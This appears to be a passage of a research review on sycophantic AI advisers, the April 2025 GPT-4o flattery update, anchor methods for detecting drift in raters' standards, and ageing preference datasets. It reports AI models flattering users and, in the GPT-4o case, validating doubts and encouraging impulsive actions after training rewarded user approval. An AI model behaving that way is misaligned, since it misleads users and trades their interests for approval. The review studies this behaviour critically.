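Sycophancy seems to hold its appeal better than warmth does. In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026) used different instructions to turn GPT-4o into three advisers. The sycophantic one affirmed the user's views, the challenging one questioned them, and the neutral one offered several perspectives without taking sides. Because language models tend to flatter by default, the researchers added a second step that removed affirming language from the neutral adviser's answers.

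Researchers randomly assigned 1,364 American adults to one of the AI advisers or to no AI. Those with an adviser had 12 conversations with it over three weeks. They discussed personal dilemmas in which they were considering something that might be unwise, such as ending a friendship or neglecting sleep.

People found the sycophantic adviser more understanding and more helpful than the neutral one, and felt better after talking to it. Of the ratings people gave after each conversation, only the one for feeling understood rose over the three weeks, and it rose faster with the sycophantic adviser. The others stayed flat or fell slightly.

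Each week, participants also rated, on a seven-point scale, how inclined they were to take personal problems to the AI and to close friends and family. The preference for people was 0.37 points smaller in the sycophantic group than in the neutral group. This difference appeared early and lasted, but it should have grown if participants had been gradually acquiring a taste for flattery.

The sycophantic group was also less satisfied with its real-world social interactions (5.51 out of 7, compared with 5.70 in the neutral group). Its members didn't spend less time with other people or feel significantly less understood by them. But they felt only 0.13 points more understood by other people than by the AI, compared with 0.56 points in the neutral group.

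Ibrahim and colleagues suggest that effortless understanding from an AI raises the standard people apply to one another. In their statistical analysis, the narrower gap accounts for 41% of the difference in satisfaction. This part of the evidence is only a correlation, and people who are unhappy with their friends may find an AI more understanding by comparison.

The researchers tested another explanation with 1,099 other people: that a flattering AI makes friends and relatives look worse by taking the user's side in quarrels. After one conversation about a conflict, people who used the sycophantic AI blamed the other person no more than those who used the neutral AI.

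Users may very quickly begin to judge human conversation by a different standard. In another of their experiments, 592 people discussed a problem with a sycophantic or neutral AI, then imagined taking it to someone they would normally confide in. Those who had used the sycophantic AI expected to need 0.18 standard deviations more effort to make that person understand. They were also more likely to feel that they had already talked about the problem enough.

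### How much flattery do people choose?

Ibrahim and colleagues also had 500 people talk briefly with each of the three advisers, without labels, and asked which one they would most like to keep talking to. Most (54.6%) chose the sycophantic one, compared with the third expected if they had chosen at random. People who chose it tended to say it understood them best, but they were no more likely than others to say it gave the most useful advice.

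This preference appeared after only three exchanges with each adviser, so it doesn't show that people had learned to like flattery. The researchers could have tested that by offering participants the same choice at the end of the three-week trial. If weeks of flattery create a taste for it, people who had used the sycophantic adviser should choose it more often than people who had used the neutral one.

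*Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025) offers a weaker test. People who had used a sycophantic model trusted its ability and morals more than people who had used a less sycophantic model trusted theirs. The size of this effect did not vary significantly with how much people used AI in everyday life. If exposure builds a taste for flattery, the effect should have been larger among heavy users, though they may differ from light users in many other ways.

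There seems to be a limit to how much flattery people want. In *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (Conlon and Schwardmann, 2026), 1,510 Americans each made ten decisions, such as how to invest money or how much to give to a stranger. Before most of the decisions, they talked to a chatbot for about three minutes. One version behaved like an ordinary assistant, and 62% of the arguments it raised supported what the person was already inclined to do. The other was also instructed to make people feel confident in their leaning, which raised the share to 77%.

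After each conversation, participants chose whether to have the same chatbot or a different one for a later decision. They knew their choice might count, because the researchers carried it out for 1% of them. On average, they chose the same chatbot about 65% of the time. The extra sycophancy lowered this share by 1.5 percentage points, which could be due to chance. It also lowered ratings of usefulness by 0.07 points and enjoyment by 0.03 on a five-point scale. These effects are tiny, but they show no demand for more flattery than an ordinary assistant already gives.

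The two studies are compatible because they compared different amounts of flattery. Ibrahim and colleagues compared a sycophantic AI with one whose affirming language they had removed. Conlon and Schwardmann compared an ordinary, mildly sycophantic AI with a more sycophantic one. People may want some flattery but not much more than they already get, just as they preferred moderate warmth in the four-week trial. The topics also differed, and people may welcome agreement about a friendship more than about an investment.

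Extra flattery may also have made the advice worse. The ordinary chatbot was sycophantic, but it narrowed the gap between the decisions of people with opposite initial leanings by 0.22 standard deviations. Of 249 experts, 82.3% had predicted that the gap would widen. Conlon and Schwardmann think the gap narrowed because the chatbot mentioned things people had overlooked. The more sycophantic version barely narrowed it. People may have liked that version slightly less because it told them less, even if they enjoyed the flattery.

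Exposure could still explain how much flattery people prefer. The researchers also tested 54 other models, and all of them supported users' leanings more than they opposed them. People may like the usual amount of flattery because companies have tuned their models to please users, or because they have got used to it. An experiment lasting about an hour can't show which explanation is right.

### Taking personal problems to an AI

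*AI emotional support is better only when chosen* (Shi, Fang and colleagues, 2026) measured whether people who talk to an AI every day become more willing to confide in one. In a study run with OpenAI, 981 people used ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. The researchers randomly assigned them to discuss personal topics, non-personal topics or anything they liked. At the start and the end, participants said whether they would choose to talk to an AI about personal issues, and whether they would choose to talk to a human. They could say yes to both.

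| Assigned topics | Would choose AI, before and after | Would choose a human, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Personal | 31.6% → 43.2% | 82.6% → 72.3% |
| Open-ended | 24.9% → 34.4% | 80.5% → 75.1% |
| Non-personal | 20.2% → 19.0% | 83.1% → 81.6% |

Using ChatGPT for non-personal topics barely changed preferences, so familiarity with the software was not enough to shift them. Shi and colleagues conclude that preferences move towards AI only when the conversation becomes personal. But occasional personal conversations may be enough, since willingness to choose AI rose almost as much in the open-ended group as in the personal group. Only 9.6% of conversations in the open-ended group were mainly about emotional support, compared with 43.1% in the personal group. *Stumbling Into AI Emotional Dependence* (2026) makes a similar argument from the same trial, and notes that ChatGPT was not instructed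 to act as an emotional supporter.

The people who finished may have been unusually receptive. The analysis includes only 39% of the 2,539 people who enrolled, mainly because the others missed surveys or daily conversations. People who disliked talking to ChatGPT every day were probably more likely to give up.

The trial also didn't vary how warm ChatGPT was. People whose conversations contained more validation of their feelings were more likely to choose AI afterwards, and the odds were almost twice as high for each additional standard deviation of validation (odds ratio 1.98). But 12 of the 13 behaviours the researchers measured predicted that choice, including how much people talked about their own problems. Someone who already wants to confide in an AI will share more problems and so receive more validation.

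In two shorter experiments, Shi and colleagues had people spend five minutes discussing an emotional experience with either an AI or a human stranger. Afterwards, 70.1% of those who had talked to the AI said they would choose an AI next time, compared with 45.5% of those who had talked to a stranger. Most of this gap came from people becoming more willing to talk to a stranger. The share preferring an AI fell from about 62% to 45.5% in the group that talked to a stranger, while it rose only from about 68% to 70.1% in the group that talked to the AI.

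People who talked to the AI found it more supportive and less judgmental than they had expected. A person can come to expect AI to listen well without valuing being listened to any more than before. A month of personal conversations could shift preferences in the same way, by changing what people expect from AI without changing how much they value being listened to.

Over longer periods, some people stop using chatbots. *Living with AI Companions* (2026) surveyed 1,182 users of Character.AI, an app for talking to AI characters, and reached 439 of them again about a year later. About a quarter of the 439 no longer used chatbots at all. The figure could be quite different among the people who didn't reply.

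### Why demand can grow while appeal fades

People in the four-week trial enjoyed warm models less over time but became sadder to stop talking to them. One explanation is that liking and wanting had begun to separate, as they can in addiction. Kirk and colleagues favour this view, though they note that participants did not show the harm that marks severe dependence.

A simpler explanation is also possible: people may have wanted more conversations with warm models because they still enjoyed them more. The warm models' appeal had faded, but at the end people still found them 4 points more engaging than the cold ones. They had also had a month to learn what AI companionship was like and to build it into their day, so they could miss it more even if they enjoyed it less than at first.

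The rise in sadness is harder to explain this way, because sadness rose as enjoyment fell. But most of the rise came at the end, when the question changed from spending a weekend without the AI to losing it altogether. To test whether wanting had separated from liking, researchers could let people keep using the AI for free after the study and record who came back. If people kept returning to a model they rated lower each week, with an equally good alternative available, that would be much stronger evidence than their answers about sadness.

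### Did people feel more understood or less?

The trials also disagree about whether people come to feel closer to an AI. Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues (2026) add a third result in *Tailored to you*. They had 992 people talk with a chatbot about relationships for 15 to 20 minutes a day on five consecutive days. Only some versions used personal information about the participant, but feelings of closeness and ratings of the chatbot's competence and usefulness rose in every group.

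| Trial | Conversations | What people rated | Change over time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Akbulut and colleagues | 5 in five days | Closeness to the AI, after each one | Rose |
| Ibrahim and colleagues | 12 in three weeks | Feeling understood, after each one | Rose slightly with the sycophantic and neutral advisers |
| Kirk and colleagues | 20 in four weeks | Feeling connected and understood, once a week | Fell by 1.70 points out of 100 a week |

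The pattern looks like the curve in many mere-exposure experiments, in which liking rises at first and then falls. But the number of conversations probably doesn't fully explain it. Participants in the four-week trial had held only about ten conversations by the second week, while those in the three-week trial felt increasingly understood over 12 conversations.

The type of conversation may matter more. An adviser can affirm the user's view of a new dilemma each time, while a model that keeps claiming to have feelings and experiences may become less convincing. Half of the participants in the four-week trial were also debating government policy, which gave the model little chance to show that it understood them. But people felt less understood over time whether their model was warm or cold, so tiring of false claims to have feelings can explain only part of the decline.

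The warmer models were also more sycophantic, so the difference between warmth and flattery is not a clean explanation either. The underlying models and the wording of the questions also differed. A trial that used both kinds of AI and asked the same questions could separate these explanations.

Despite this disagreement, two of the trials suggest a similar effect on how people see one another. Akbulut and colleagues found that people in two of their three groups became less comfortable asking friends, acquaintances and experts for advice. The exception was the group whose chatbot used answers from a long questionnaire. The researchers suggest this chatbot seemed more like a machine and so was less of a substitute for a person, but they did not test this. The study also had no group without a chatbot, so some of the change could have come from a week of thinking about relationship problems.

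### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

In the best-known case of a company rewarding flattery, OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o on Thursday, 24 April 2025, and finished the next day. By Sunday, its staff could see that the model was not behaving as intended. Besides flattering users, it validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI changed the model's hidden instructions late that night and began restoring the previous version on Monday, which took about 24 hours.

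OpenAI's update combined several changes, including better use of user feedback, memory and more recent data. Each had looked beneficial when tested alone. One change added a reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which OpenAI says can favour agreeable answers. Its early assessment was that the changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy, so the ratings were probably only part of the cause.

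The warning signs before release were weak. The model did well on OpenAI's standard tests, and the small number of users who tried it seemed to like it. Some expert testers said that its behaviour "felt" slightly off, and some worried about its tone and style. But OpenAI had not asked them to look for sycophancy, and none of its pre-release tests measured it. The company chose to trust the users' approval over the testers' impressions, and later said that this was the wrong call.

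This episode shows that training can reward a preference people already have, as it does with their slight preference for longer answers. OpenAI's account gives no evidence that users' taste for flattery had grown, and the update was available for less than a week, which is hardly long enough to develop a new taste. The protests over GPT-4o's removal that August differ because people had by then used the model for more than a year.

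OpenAI quickly reversed the update, and it is unclear why the wider release went badly when users had liked the update in the test. The two groups of users were different, and the company's staff were also judging the model by their own standards. Flattery may also please people in a single answer but annoy them once they notice that every idea gets the same praise. This would fit the finding that people stop trusting a pleasant feeling once they have another explanation for it. OpenAI has not published ratings that would show whether the same users changed their minds.

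OpenAI said in its first account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and had not fully considered how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time. It promised to give more weight to long-term satisfaction. The four-week trial shows how much the timing of feedback can matter. People rated the warm models as more engaging, by a margin almost three times as large after the first conversation as after the twentieth.

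## How can fixed answers reveal a change in raters' standards?

Researchers can save a set of answers, called anchor responses, and have people rate them again months later. If the scores fall, the cause must be the raters or how they did the rating, because the answers are the same. Developers can also use anchors to correct a new model's score when raters have become stricter. Examiners and speech researchers have used similar methods for years, and a related correction removed most of the rise in rejections on Arena. The method's main weakness, shown in the speech experiments, is that people score the same recording differently depending on what else they hear.

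### The procedure

1. Save a few hundred prompts with their answers, from several models and of varied quality. Keep the formatting exactly as raters saw it.
2. Have people rate these answers along with the other answers in the first round.
3. In each later round, mix the saved answers in with new ones at random positions, without a model name or date.
4. Bring back some of the earlier raters, and recruit new ones in the same way as before.
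5. Use the saved answers to estimate a period effect, the amount by which everyone's ratings are higher or lower in one round than in another.

Returning raters can show whether the same people's standards have changed, but their practice at rating, which new raters lack, may have caused the change. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) lists as an open question how repetitive labelling shifts a person's preferences.

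Chen and colleagues recommend asking raters which answer in every pair is better and whether each is acceptable. If raters' threshold for acceptance rose, only their replies about acceptability would change.

### Separating the answer, the rater and the period

The simplest model of a rating has four parts:

rating = answer + rater + period + error

"Answer" is the answer's quality, "rater" is the person's generosity relative to other raters, and "period" is the shift that affects everyone in that round. "Error" covers everything else, such as the rater's mood. Adding a point to every answer's quality and subtracting one from every rater's generosity would leave the ratings unchanged, so researchers need reference points. They can set the period effect to zero in the first round and measure each rater's generosity against one rater or the average.

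| Part | What researchers need to estimate it | What they must assume |
|---|---|---|
| Answer | Several ratings of the same answer | It is worth as much in later rounds as in the first |
| Rater | People who rate some of the same answers | Each person is equally strict or generous with every answer |
| Period | People who rate the same anchors in two rounds | The shift is equal for every answer, and memory and practice have no effect |
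| Error | Repeated ratings within one round | It averages zero and is unrelated to who rates which answer |

Suppose Ana and Ben rate an old model, and a year later Ana and Chloe rate a new one. In both rounds they also rate the same anchors. Their average scores out of 10 are:

| Answers | Ana, first round | Ben, first round | Ana, a year later | Chloe, a year later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anchors | 7.0 | 7.4 | 6.4 | 5.9 |
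| Old model | 6.9 | 7.3 | – | – |
| New model | – | – | 6.9 | 6.4 |

By the standards of the first round, the new model scores 7.7, which is 0.6 more than the old model's 7.1. Its actual average was 6.65, but the anchors' scores fell from 7.2 to 6.15, so we add back that drop of 1.05.

Only part of the drop comes from a change in standards. Ana scored the same anchors 0.6 lower than before, so the period effect is −0.6. The other 0.45 comes from a change in the rater pool, because Ben, who was 0.4 more generous than Ana, was replaced by Chloe, who is 0.5 stricter than Ana. A developer who only wants to correct the new model's score can add back the whole drop without returning raters. Returning raters are essential for finding out whether people's standards have changed.

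A real study would need far more than one returning rater. Practice might also explain some of Ana's 0.6, and comparing newcomers from different periods, as in the Arena study, would help rule that out.

The correction also fails if raters' standards shift more for some answers than for others. If raters have become stricter only about middling answers, as the experiments with rare bad cases would predict, ratings of excellent anchors would barely change, and a correction based on them would be too small. *MUSHRA–1S* (2025), a paper on listening tests, adds that "bad" and "excellent" each cover a wider range of quality than the labels between them, so a recording near either end can seem better or worse than before and still get the same label. Most anchors should therefore be middling, with a few near the ends to check whether the shift is equal.

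### Old exam scripts and old voices

The National Assessment of Educational Progress, which tests samples of American school pupils, faces the same problem with written answers. If average marks rise, either the pupils have improved or the markers have become more generous. Its markers therefore rescore some answers from earlier years, and staff compare the new marks with the original ones. An exam board can retrain markers who no longer follow its scoring guide. Chatbot users have no such guide, so fixed answers can show that their standards have changed but not which standard is right.

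Speech research offers a closer parallel. In the Blizzard Challenge, listeners rate computer voices, usually from 1 to 5. For *Back to the Future*, Le Maguer, King and Harte (2022) had people again rate the best example of each older technology from the 2013 contest, this time alongside four modern systems. The old systems' average scores fell by one point. Their order did not change, but the difference between two of them was no longer statistically significant, according to Cooper and Yamagishi (2023), in *Investigating Range-Equalizing Bias in Mean Opinion Score Ratings of Synthesized Speech*.

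Listeners may have become stricter after years of hearing better voices. But the new test also included better systems alongside the old ones, and listeners tend to use the whole scale whatever they hear. If the best voices in a test are excellent, a decent one may get a 2 because it is among the worst.

In *How do Voices from Past Speech Synthesis Challenges Compare Today?*, Cooper and Yamagishi (2021) had 304 listeners rate 187 speech synthesis systems in a single test. Most of the systems came from contests held between 2008 and 2020. Within each contest, the systems' new average scores correlated with the old ones at 0.91 or more, yet in one contest the typical gap between a system's old and new scores was 0.77 points. Correlations for individual recordings were lower, between 0.55 and 0.87, so researchers should average over many fixed answers.

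For their 2023 paper, Cooper and Yamagishi had other listeners rate only the top 93, 46, 23 or 11 systems from that test. No recording from the top 11 had received the lowest rating in the large test, but many did when listeners heard only those 11. The worst of the 11 systems scored 1.28 points lower than it had in the large test.

Some of that drop may have come from a difference in listeners rather than from the other systems in the test, because the listeners in the large test were Japanese and those in the smaller tests were native English speakers. Comparing two of the smaller tests avoids this problem. The same system scored 0.89 points below its original score when listeners heard it among 23 systems, and 1.28 points below when they heard it among 11. Being heard alongside better systems therefore seems to have lowered its score by about 0.4 points.

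The full-point drop in the 2013 systems' scores is therefore weak evidence that listeners' standards had risen over the years. Le Maguer, King and Harte later ran four experiments based on the same contest. ADAPT's *Innovative Research Sheds Light on Limitations of Popular Evaluation Metric* reports that the presence of both better and worse systems affected scores.

The same problem may affect published scores. The speech system Tacotron 2 scored 4.53 in its developers' 2018 study, 4.20 in a 2020 study and 3.01 in a 2022 study. Cooper and Yamagishi warn that these results are not directly comparable, because the studies used different listeners, sentences and training data. But they suspect that part of the decline came from comparing the system with increasingly good ones.

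Scores can be very stable when the other items being rated stay the same. In *MOS vs. AB*, Camp, Kenter and colleagues (2023) reran 113 of Google's listening tests from the previous year, with the same questions and nearly 1,000 recordings per test. In the tests that asked for a score, listeners heard only one system, so the mix of systems could not change. The original and repeated scores differed by an average of 0.015 points, with a margin of error of 0.021. Camp and colleagues had chosen a one-year gap partly because they expected no drop in that time. Chatbots may have improved faster in 2023 and 2024, so this result does not rule out a change in their users' standards.

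### Correcting the Arena votes

Arena had no saved answers, but its frozen models could serve a similar purpose. Chen and colleagues took the eighteen frozen models that had at least 10,000 votes over at least four months. For each model, they estimated how rejections rose from month to month on pairs that did not include it, then subtracted this rise from the votes on the model's own pairs. They left the model out of the estimate so that its own trend would not affect the correction.

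Before the correction, rejections had risen significantly for seventeen of the eighteen models. A company that tracked each model separately would have concluded that all seventeen had got worse. The correction cut the average rise by about 86%, from 1.40 to 0.19 percentage points a month. After it, rejections still rose significantly for three models and fell significantly for one.

This is strong evidence that the models shared a trend, and that votes on some models can be used to correct the verdicts on others. It is weaker evidence about what caused the trend. If visitors had started asking every model harder questions, the month effects would have included that too, and the correction would have worked just as well. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that saved answers are a stricter test because the prompts also stay the same.

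Removing the whole trend is not always desirable either. Suppose users reject 20% of a chatbot's answers both this year and last year, but would have rejected only 15% of this year's answers by last year's standards. The chatbot has improved, but its users are no more satisfied. Chen and colleagues suggest publishing both figures.

Fixing one model's score on a leaderboard cannot show whether raters' standards have changed. LMArena held Mixtral 8x7B at 1,114 points and called this "anchoring," but the method doesn't involve rating saved answers again. Suppose a newer model wins 76% of the votes with a winner against Mixtral, which puts it 200 points ahead, at 1,314. A year later, voters reject both models' answers twice as often, but when they do pick a winner, they still choose the newer model 76% of the time. If the leaderboard counts only votes with a winner, the scores are still 1,114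 and 1,314.

If each "both are bad" vote counts as half a win for each model, the newer model's lead shrinks even though only the voters have changed. Mixtral's score could not fall even if voters rejected every answer it gave.

### How often people disagree with themselves

People often rate the same thing differently on different days even when their standards have not changed, so a period effect has to be distinguishable from this noise.

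In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) looked for people in the PRISM data who had rated almost identical prompts and answers more than once. Of 683 such pairs of ratings, 136 differed by at least 15 points on a scale from 1 to 100. One person rated the same stock reply to "Hello" at 10, 50 and 100.

Ghafouri and colleagues take this as an example of a rating with no real preference behind it. The other answers rated alongside it could also partly explain it. PRISM participants usually rated several answers to the same prompt together, so a stock greeting could have been the best of the group on one occasion and the worst on another. A test that keeps the other answers the same might therefore have less noise than these figures suggest.

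People also change their minds about choices. Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025), in *Moral Change or Noise?*, asked people which of two imaginary patients should receive a kidney. Six of these choices appeared twice in every session, with the details and the patients' positions reshuffled so that people would not recognise the repeats. The 404 people who completed at least three sessions departed from their usual answer 6% to 20% of the time on average, depending on the choice, and did so more often when the choice was hard.

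The design would suit anchors well, even though choosing between patients is very different from rating a chatbot. The difference between two ratings of the same anchor in one session gives an estimate of the noise, and the difference between ratings made months apart also includes any real change.

If raters' standards rise, more of their verdicts on fixed answers change from "accept" to "reject" than the other way. Some verdicts also change in both directions by chance. Suppose raters judge the same fixed answers in two rounds, giving 1,000 verdicts each time, and 150 of the verdicts change. If 85 change from "accept" to "reject" and 65 change the other way, chance could explain the difference. If 105 change to "reject" and 45 change to "accept", the rejection rate has risen by 6 percentage points, far more than chance would usually produce.

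If raters score answers out of 100 and each rating has a random error with a standard deviation of 15 points, the difference between two ratings of the same answer has a standard deviation of about 21 points. Researchers would then need about 390 repeated ratings to have an 80% chance of detecting a 3-point shift.

That calculation treats the 390 ratings as independent, but a person who is strict with one answer is likely to be strict with the next. Camp and colleagues found that the usual method, which ignores this, underestimated the error in average scores by a factor of up to 2.8. Votes from the same week can also shift together. In the Arena study, the standard error of the monthly rise was 0.18 when Chen and colleagues allowed for shared weekly changes, and would have been 0.07 otherwise. Collecting more ratings from the same few people in the same week therefore adds little precision.

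Inconsistent raters can also bias an average. Ghafouri and colleagues report that in PluriHarms, a dataset of harm ratings for prompts, the more consistent half of the raters gave scores about 13 points higher on a 100-point scale. If inconsistent raters drop out between rounds, the average could rise even if nobody's standards have changed. Comparing each returning rater's scores only with their own earlier ones avoids this.

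Choosing anchors that scored high in the first round can also create a false drop, because some of those scores were high partly by luck and will tend to fall the next time. Researchers should choose anchors without looking at the scores they will later use for comparison.

### What can spoil the comparison

Returning raters may remember an answer and repeat their old score, which would hide a change in standards. A large set of fixed answers helps because each rater can then see some answers again and others for the first time. If scores fall only for the answers that are new to the rater, the rater is probably repeating remembered scores for the others.

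Developers can also replace anchors that have become too familiar, as long as people rate the old and new sets together in at least one round. But each replacement adds error. If each link between sets has a standard error of 0.1, the combined standard error after nine links is 0.3, so some of the original anchors are worth keeping.

Saved answers can also become dated. A phone recommendation that was right in 2023 may be wrong now, and a rater who marks it down for that has not become stricter. Prompts whose correct answers don't change, such as a request to explain a proof, reduce this problem. Even then, raters may recognise an old model's stock phrases and mark a correct answer down for being old.

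Later rounds will usually contain better new answers, so anchors can lose points for the same reason the old voices did. Fixed references do not fully prevent this. Cooper and Yamagishi describe earlier listening experiments in which the references stayed the same but scores still depended on the other recordings.

Researchers could instead have some people rate the anchors among other saved answers, in the same mix every time, and have others rate them among current answers. If the anchors' ratings fell in the unchanging mix, that would suggest that people arrived with higher standards. Any extra drop among current answers would come from the answers around them. To correct a new model's score, a developer should use the anchor ratings given among current answers, because people rated the new model's answers alongside those same answers.

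Standards can also change within a session. *Who Validates the Validators?* (Shankar et al., 2024) describes this as criteria drift. People need criteria to grade a model's outputs, but grading the outputs helps them work out what their criteria are. For example, a rater may first think about invented sources when the tenth answer contains one, then check for them in every later answer. If the anchors come early in one round and late in the next, criteria drift will look like a period effect. Placing the anchors at random positions prevents this, and repeating a few at the start and end of a session would measure the drift.

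Something similar may happen over several days. In the kidney study, the more consistent participants came to rely on fewer details about the patients from one session to the next. Keswani and colleagues say that these people may have been getting tired or forming clearer views. A developer would probably want to ignore tiredness but learn from clearer views, and can't tell which it was from the choices alone.

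With only a few anchors, a developer may see that scores have changed but miss a change in raters' tastes. If every anchor is plain text, a change in the taste weight w for formatting will not affect their scores. If half the anchors are heavily formatted, and raters now score those 0.4 points higher while scoring the plain ones as before, the average rises by 0.2. This looks as if raters have become slightly more generous. But if the developer subtracts 0.2 from every new answer's score, formatted answers will still be scored 0.2 too high and plain ones 0.2 too low.

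To detect such a change, researchers need pairs of anchors that differ only in the feature they are studying. They also need many ratings, especially to follow individuals. Chen and colleagues could estimate each person's weights only poorly from PRISM, where half of the participants had six or fewer conversations. Each round should also add some new anchors, because old ones can't contain features that no model had at the time.

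Anchors could also help researchers tell whether people have raised their threshold or are looking more closely, which they could not determine from Arena's votes. Chen and colleagues suggest using answers with known flaws. Researchers could save two versions of each answer, one sound and one with a planted error such as a wrong date, and show each rater only one of them. Acceptance should fall mainly for the flawed versions if people are checking more carefully, but for the sound versions too if their threshold has risen. Researchers could also ask raters to mark any errors they notice, to measure directly whether they now catch more.

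## Do preference datasets go out of date as standards move?

Labels that mark an answer as good or bad go out of date when standards rise, but choices between two answers seem to last longer. Preference datasets also age because people start asking for different things and models write better answers. The evidence for both of these changes is stronger than the evidence that people's preferences between answers have changed. Researchers have proposed giving old labels less weight, but have tested this mostly on simulated drift.

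### Old prompts, old answers and old judges

Developers reuse preference datasets for years. *When In-Distribution Gains Fail* (2026) trained reward models on Anthropic's Helpful and Harmless datasets from 2022, UltraFeedback from 2023 and HelpSteer3 from 2025. The two from 2022 supplied about 69% of the training examples. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) found that 16 of the top 20 reward models on RewardBench, a standard test, shared a base model or had very similar training data. It concluded that open preference datasets had made little progress since September 2024.

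The prompts in a preference dataset may no longer resemble what people ask. According to *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025), the share of Arena prompts in languages other than English rose from 23.9% in April 2023 to 43.5% in January 2025, and Russian alone rose from 1% to 15.7% by December 2024. Maths, coding and longer conversations also became more common. Prompts from consecutive months overlap more, and 7.3% of those from December 2024 were repeated word for word in January.

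A choice between two answers to an old prompt can still be right, even if few people now ask that question. But the average over all the prompts goes out of date when the mix of prompts changes. *The Leaderboard Illusion* shows this with a simulation of four models, in which model B beats model D 90% of the time on one kind of task but only 20% of the time on another. The simulated prompts shifted from the first kind of task to the second. Removing D halfway through produced a different final ranking of the four models than keeping it, although the judges had not changed. A developer can correct for such a shift by giving more weight to examples that resemble today's prompts, whatever their age.

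The answers in a dataset can also be too weak to teach a reward model much about current answers. *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025) combined about 50,000 pairs from HelpSteer2 and HelpSteer3 with about 32,000 new ones. In each new pair, the stronger of two DeepSeek models wrote a deliberately bad answer and the weaker one wrote a good answer, because otherwise the good answer would have been too easy for a reward model to pick out. The researchers knew which answer was meant to be bad, so they could bring the answers up to date without asking anyone for new judgments.

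The people or AI models that judged a dataset's answers may have applied a different standard. On Arena, voters increasingly rejected both answers even though the models had not changed, but in 2024 those who picked a winner chose the stronger model as often as before. *HelpSteer3-Preference* describes RewardBench as no longer relevant for the best reward models, partly because GPT-4 decided which answer was correct for some of the benchmark's hard chat prompts. The benchmark therefore favours reward models that learned from GPT-4's judgments.

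Some labels go out of date within days because the user learns something new about the answer, even though their standard may not have changed. For example, a user may give a travel plan a thumbs-up and then find that the museum is closed on Mondays. *Stayin' Aligned Over Time* (2026) argues that judgments collected on the spot can mislead when people learn the consequences of an answer only later.

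### A reward model that aged in a month

Meta's work on AI characters shows that a reward model can do badly on newer data. Nie and colleagues trained a series of reward models in late 2024, each on all the preference data up to a certain date, and tested them on every batch. The table shows how often each model agreed with the raters' choices in saved conversations. Guessing would score 50%.

| Training data up to | September batch | October batch | November batch | December batch |
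|---|---|---|---|---|
| 23 September | 72.5% | 57.2% | 55.8% | 57.5% |
| 18 October | 71.5% | 72.1% | 55.7% | 55.5% |
| 18 November | 73.2% | 74.3% | 72.5% | 61.9% |
| 29 December | 74.2% | 73.5% | 75.4% | 74.2% |

The September reward model did poorly on October's data but no worse on December's. If raters' preferences had been moving steadily away from September's, its accuracy should have kept falling. More likely, each batch had its own mix of prompts and answers, and a reward model had to be trained on that mix to score it accurately.

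Adding newer batches also did not reduce accuracy on older ones. If raters had reversed many of their preferences, the old and new labels would have contradicted each other and the later models should have been less accurate. Nie and colleagues attribute the stable accuracy to keeping the rating guidelines almost constant. But it does not prove that raters' tastes stayed the same, because a reward model might also learn to recognise a batch from its prompts or writing style and apply different preferences to each. The labels also could not have shown a rise in the acceptance threshold, because they were all choices between answers.

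Companies sometimes change the standard on purpose. When the twelfth version of Meta's model used too many emoji, Nie and colleagues adjusted the guidelines and the mix of data, and later versions used fewer. Old labels that reward emoji could conflict with the new guidelines even if the raters' tastes hadn't changed.

### Which labels survive?

Suppose answer A has a quality of 1.0 and is short (length 0), and answer B has a quality of 0.7 and is long (length 1). With a taste weight w of 0.2 for length, raters value A at 1.0 and B at 0.9. The table shows the labels they would give as first the acceptance threshold r and then w increases.

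| Question | 2023: r = 0.8, w = 0.2 | 2025: r = 1.2, w = 0.2 | 2025: r = 1.2, w = 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is A acceptable? | Yes | No | No |
| Is B acceptable? | Yes | No | No |
| Which is better? | A | A | B |

A dataset that combines the first two columns contains both an "accept" and a "reject" label for answer A, though neither rater made a mistake. A reward model trained without the dates will treat A as borderline, when it was comfortably acceptable in 2023 and clearly unacceptable in 2025. Raters prefer A to B in both years. The preference reverses only in the last column, where w has passed 0.3 and B's extra length makes up for its lower quality.

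Mixing accept-or-reject labels from different years can hide improvements between models, as well as add noise. Suppose people accepted an old model's answer 80% of the time in 2023 but would accept it only 60% of the time in 2025. People rated a newer model's answer only in 2025, and accepted it 80% of the time. A reward model trained on both results will score the two answers equally. But if the stricter standard lowers the log-odds of acceptance equally for both answers, people would have accepted the newer one about 91% of the time in 2023.

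Changing standards matter less if a developer uses star ratings only to see which of two answers the same rater scored higher. A rater who becomes stricter about both answers will usually still put them in the same order, but some pairs can become ties. If a rater rounds to whole stars, answers worth 3.6 and 3.4 get 4 and 3. If the rater later takes 0.2 off each answer before rounding, both get 3. *When In-Distribution Gains Fail* removed pairs with equal scores, so a stricter rater would have contributed fewer examples.

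### Moral choices over eight days

The kidney study by Keswani and colleagues gives the most direct evidence that choices between two options can go out of date. In each of five sessions, participants made 60 choices between pairs of imaginary patients, described by eight details such as years on the waiting list, number of children and past violent crimes. The sessions were about two days apart and spanned a little over eight days. The researchers could analyse fewer than a third of the 1,410 participants, because the others completed too few sessions or failed attention checks.

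The researchers repeated choices of varying difficulty. In the easiest, seven details favoured one patient and one favoured the other. In the hardest, four details favoured each patient. People changed their answers up to a fifth of the time on average, and more often if they took many details into account.

The researchers fitted a separate statistical model to each person's choices in each session to see whether people's reasons had changed as well as their answers. They checked how often a person's models from two sessions predicted the same choice of patient. Agreement fell slightly as the time between sessions grew (a correlation of −0.12).

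The 147 people who were steadiest on both measures simplified their choices over time, while the 153 who were least steady on both kept changing how much weight they gave to different details.

Keswani and colleagues then trained a small neural network on each person's choices from one session and used it to predict that person's later choices. For the least steady group, networks trained on the first session made more mistakes the further ahead they predicted. The researchers estimated that each doubling in the number of choices since training added about 0.8 percentage points to the error, compared with 0.4 points for the steadiest group. The least steady group's errors also grew significantly for networks trained on the third or fourth session, but not for those trained on the second.

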